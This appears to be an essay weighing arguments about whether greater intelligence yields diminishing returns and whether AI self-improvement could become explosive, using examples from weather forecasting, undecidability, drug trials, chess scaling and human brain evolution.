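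Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that nearly all of them lack knowledge or interest, not ability. He compared them to a friend who will never learn Mandarin because he doesn't want to enough. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the similar IQs of identical twins raised apart. But even if Deutsch is right, very few of these adults will contribute to quantum computing, so their equal potential has little effect on what people achieve.

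Deutsch could reply that we will eventually add hardware to our brains and think as fast as any machine. But people with that hardware would be far more capable than anyone alive today, so this is hardly a reason to think more intelligence would be of little use.

### What no mind can work out

Some questions are out of reach for any mind because the world does not supply the answer. Yudkowsky gives a simple case in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. After M heads and N tails, a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability of another head at

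$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

More intelligence helps only while there is still a pattern to find. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule gets close to that figure within a few hundred flips, and a superintelligence that knew the exact figure from the start would still guess only 73% of the flips correctly. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule keeps putting the chance of heads near 50%, while a child soon predicts every flip.

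Weather has patterns, but small errors in the measurements grow until they hide them. Let ε₀ be the error in today's measurements and Δ the error at which a forecast becomes useless. If errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every two days, the forecast stays useful for this many days:

$$T = 2 \ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate adds 2 ln 1000, or about 14 days. One extra day requires measurements 1.65 times as accurate, and 30 extra days require measurements 3.3 million times as accurate.

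Real forecasts have an outer limit of about two weeks because errors in small features grow faster, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1969. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from features 2,500 km wide to features 5,000 km wide, and that each earlier doubling took 63% as long as the next, a ratio that comes from a standard theory of turbulence. Even an error that began in an infinitely small eddy would then ruin the forecast within

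$$\frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

Better measurements bring the forecast closer to this limit but never past it.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. A superintelligence running on a computer would also be a program, so it would have the same limit.

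Turing's proof rules out a single method for all cases, but people can still settle many cases one at a time. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state Turing machines of the simplest kind ever stop when started on a blank tape. More intelligence could probably take us far beyond five states, but for at least one machine with about 750 states, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question. Deutsch says undecidable questions limit prediction more than understanding. If a law of physics contained a function nobody could calculate, physicists could still write it down and study its properties.

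Other questions can't be answered because no evidence of the answer exists. If someone encrypts a six-letter message by shifting each letter by a random amount, and uses each set of shifts only once, the result fits "attack" exactly as well as "retire". Without the shifts, nobody, however intelligent, can work out which message was sent. Many facts about the past are probably lost in the same way, such as most of what Socrates said.

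These limits apply to every mind, but none is at the human level, and there are often ways round them. People who can't forecast next month's heat can install air conditioning. Yudkowsky points out that someone from 1517 could have studied an air conditioner's design without realising it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. A more intelligent mind might find many solutions of this kind, even if it couldn't predict the weather.

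### Experiments and other bottlenecks

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines at an ever faster pace. His main point was that a brain is only one part of a larger system. He wrote that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing, and that people with very high IQs seldom have exceptional power today. He also argued that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts hold it back, which he thought was why science had advanced at a roughly steady rate. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools.

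In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that the modest power of human geniuses is little evidence of what greater intelligence could do, since their brains were about as large and fast as everyone else's. Judging by them would be like concluding that nobody could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Large groups don't always make up for a lack of individual ability either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum.

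Go is a poor guide to biology or economics, however. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, bases his argument on this difference in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading existing research, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. A computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to test it against real cells. Kelly thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

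The last claim is too strong, because some discoveries need a new idea rather than a new experiment. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 by thinking about gravity in a new way.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a drug takes four years of planning and three rounds of trials lasting two years each. Instant planning would cut the total from ten years to six. If a better mind also chose the right trial first, the total would fall to two. The TasteVal study is some evidence that AI models can reduce the experimentation needed, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human attempts. But those experiments ran on computers, and better thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

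Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) observes that Chollet's argument about software concerns how useful software can be, not whether machines can become more intelligent. Even as an argument about usefulness, it is probably much stronger for medicine than for mathematics, because proofs don't require a laboratory.

### Whether self-improvement runs away

Machines could also use their intelligence to design better machines. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

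A simplified version shows what this means. Suppose that each unit of progress makes AI better at research, which brings r further units of progress, and so on. The total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If r is 1, the sum grows without limit. If the feedback is weaker, with r between 0.1 and 0.2, AI's help adds only 11% to 25% to what people would have achieved without it.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) gives the main reasons for Naam's estimate: AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability produced a smaller speed-up than the last, and Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress was accelerating, but also that each unit of progress had become more expensive.

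A report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggests the opposite. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the pace of earlier years, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help accounted for roughly 40% of that year's progress. But Anthropic commissioned the report, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

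Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the feedback to become much stronger because AI research has measures of success that a computer can check. His examples in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* are how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that models can't cheat on is most of the work. Her objection is a good reason to doubt the speed Patel predicts, but researchers have already found measures good enough to produce large gains.

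This dispute is mainly about speed. If r stays below 1, AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion without human help, but people can keep improving it. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

### Exponential computing and linear gains

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence has risen much more slowly than the resources behind it. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad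 finds implausible.

If the ability to design better machines also has returns like those in chess, self-improvement could be slow. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, supposes that the speed at which a machine's intelligence I improves depends only on the logarithm of I:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \approx t \log t$$

Intelligence would then rise about 15-fold between times 100 and 1,000, rather than the tenfold of linear growth. It would keep rising without a ceiling, but it would not explode. An earlier post on the same Princeton CITP blog, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, says machines will almost certainly surpass us eventually.

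The lines are straight partly because of the scales used. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the 1,300 points that programs gained between 1967 and 1997 multiplied those odds by about 1,800. Weather forecasts have also improved linearly, by roughly a day per decade, but each extra day requires forecasters to reduce errors by the same factor. Thorstad's examples could equally well illustrate exponential progress.

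Thorstad anticipates this and invites critics to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. There are now at least two. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete, measured by the time people need to do them, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In TasteVal, the models' efficiency with experiments doubled about every three months. People can dispute these scales too, and spending on AI grew exponentially over the same periods.

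A small gain can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river is useless until the last tenth is built. Protein folding, one of Thorstad's own examples, crossed such a threshold in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began to predict many structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. In mathematics, the top score on Epoch's index had been rising steadily when AI suddenly resolved dozens of famous problems.

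Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Deutsch blames such declines on the culture of academic research. Thorstad replies that they come from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not prevent them.

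He is probably right that any researcher will eventually run short of easy problems, but which problems are easy depends on the researcher. In 2026, AI solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the diminishing returns of human research were a poor predictor of what a more capable researcher could find.

### What human evolution suggests

More intelligence brought enormous returns in the change from apes to humans. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each equal step in ability required a tenfold increase in brain size, a fourfold increase would have produced only 0.6 of a step. Yudkowsky infers that most of the improvement came from better "algorithms", meaning ways of processing information. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each further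 improvement took much longer to evolve than the last.

Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. Natural selection should divide the body's energy so that a little extra would help as much in the brain as in the immune system. If brains had become more efficient while extra thinking brought less and less benefit, our ancestors could have saved energy with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit of extra brain tissue must have been rising.

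But cooking and better tools may have made energy easier to get, so brains could have grown even if the benefits of a larger brain didn't increase. Brain size also levelled off about 300,000 years ago, which could mean the benefits did too.

Culture makes the human case harder to interpret. Once people could pass on knowledge, each generation could build on the last, and Yudkowsky admits that this may have been a one-time gain. A human without culture might not achieve much more than a chimpanzee. The human case therefore shows that a modest change in brains can have enormous effects, but not that the next change would too.

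Yudkowsky also argues that there is no known reason why intelligence should become much harder to improve just above the human level. This seems right, and there also seems to be no known reason why it should become much less useful there, since the problems we face in nature were not designed to be just within human reach.

His prediction about self-improving machines has held up less well so far. He expected most of them either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. AI now does a large share of the research behind its successors, and progress has been fast without becoming explosive. This could still be the narrow range he described.

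### How to recognise flattening returns

In 2025 Jeffrey Arle proposed an "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis". An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches but never reaches, so the thesis is a stronger claim than diminishing returns. The table shows the difference with an invented example, in which each row uses ten times as much computing as the row before.

| Tenfold increases in computing | Score if each one halves the distance to 100 | Score if each one adds 10 points |
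|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 20 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 40 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 20 | 99.9999 | 200 |

Both columns describe diminishing returns to computing, but only the first has an asymptote. The two look the same near the top of a test with a maximum score, so the 100% that models have reached on ARC-AGI-3 does little to show which is right. Open-ended measures are more informative, and neither Epoch's index nor the count of solved open problems showed any sign of levelling off in 2026. These results are strong evidence against an asymptote at the human level in mathematics, but not against a higher one. They also answer Kelly's 2017 question about what evidence there was that the limit of intelligence "is not us".

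Models could keep becoming more intelligent without becoming more useful. The best way to test this would be to give successive models the same unsolved problems, data, computing budget and laboratory access. If newer models did better on unfamiliar reasoning tasks but made no more discoveries than older ones, extra intelligence would have stopped helping in that field. If they made more discoveries only when they could run more experiments, the bottleneck would be laboratory access.

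Such a comparison would need to cover many fields, because returns to intelligence could flatten in one long before another. Weather forecasts may already reach within days of the furthest ahead that weather can be predicted. In medicine, it would be good evidence of flattening if much better models reduced neither the number of trials nor the years needed for each successful drug.
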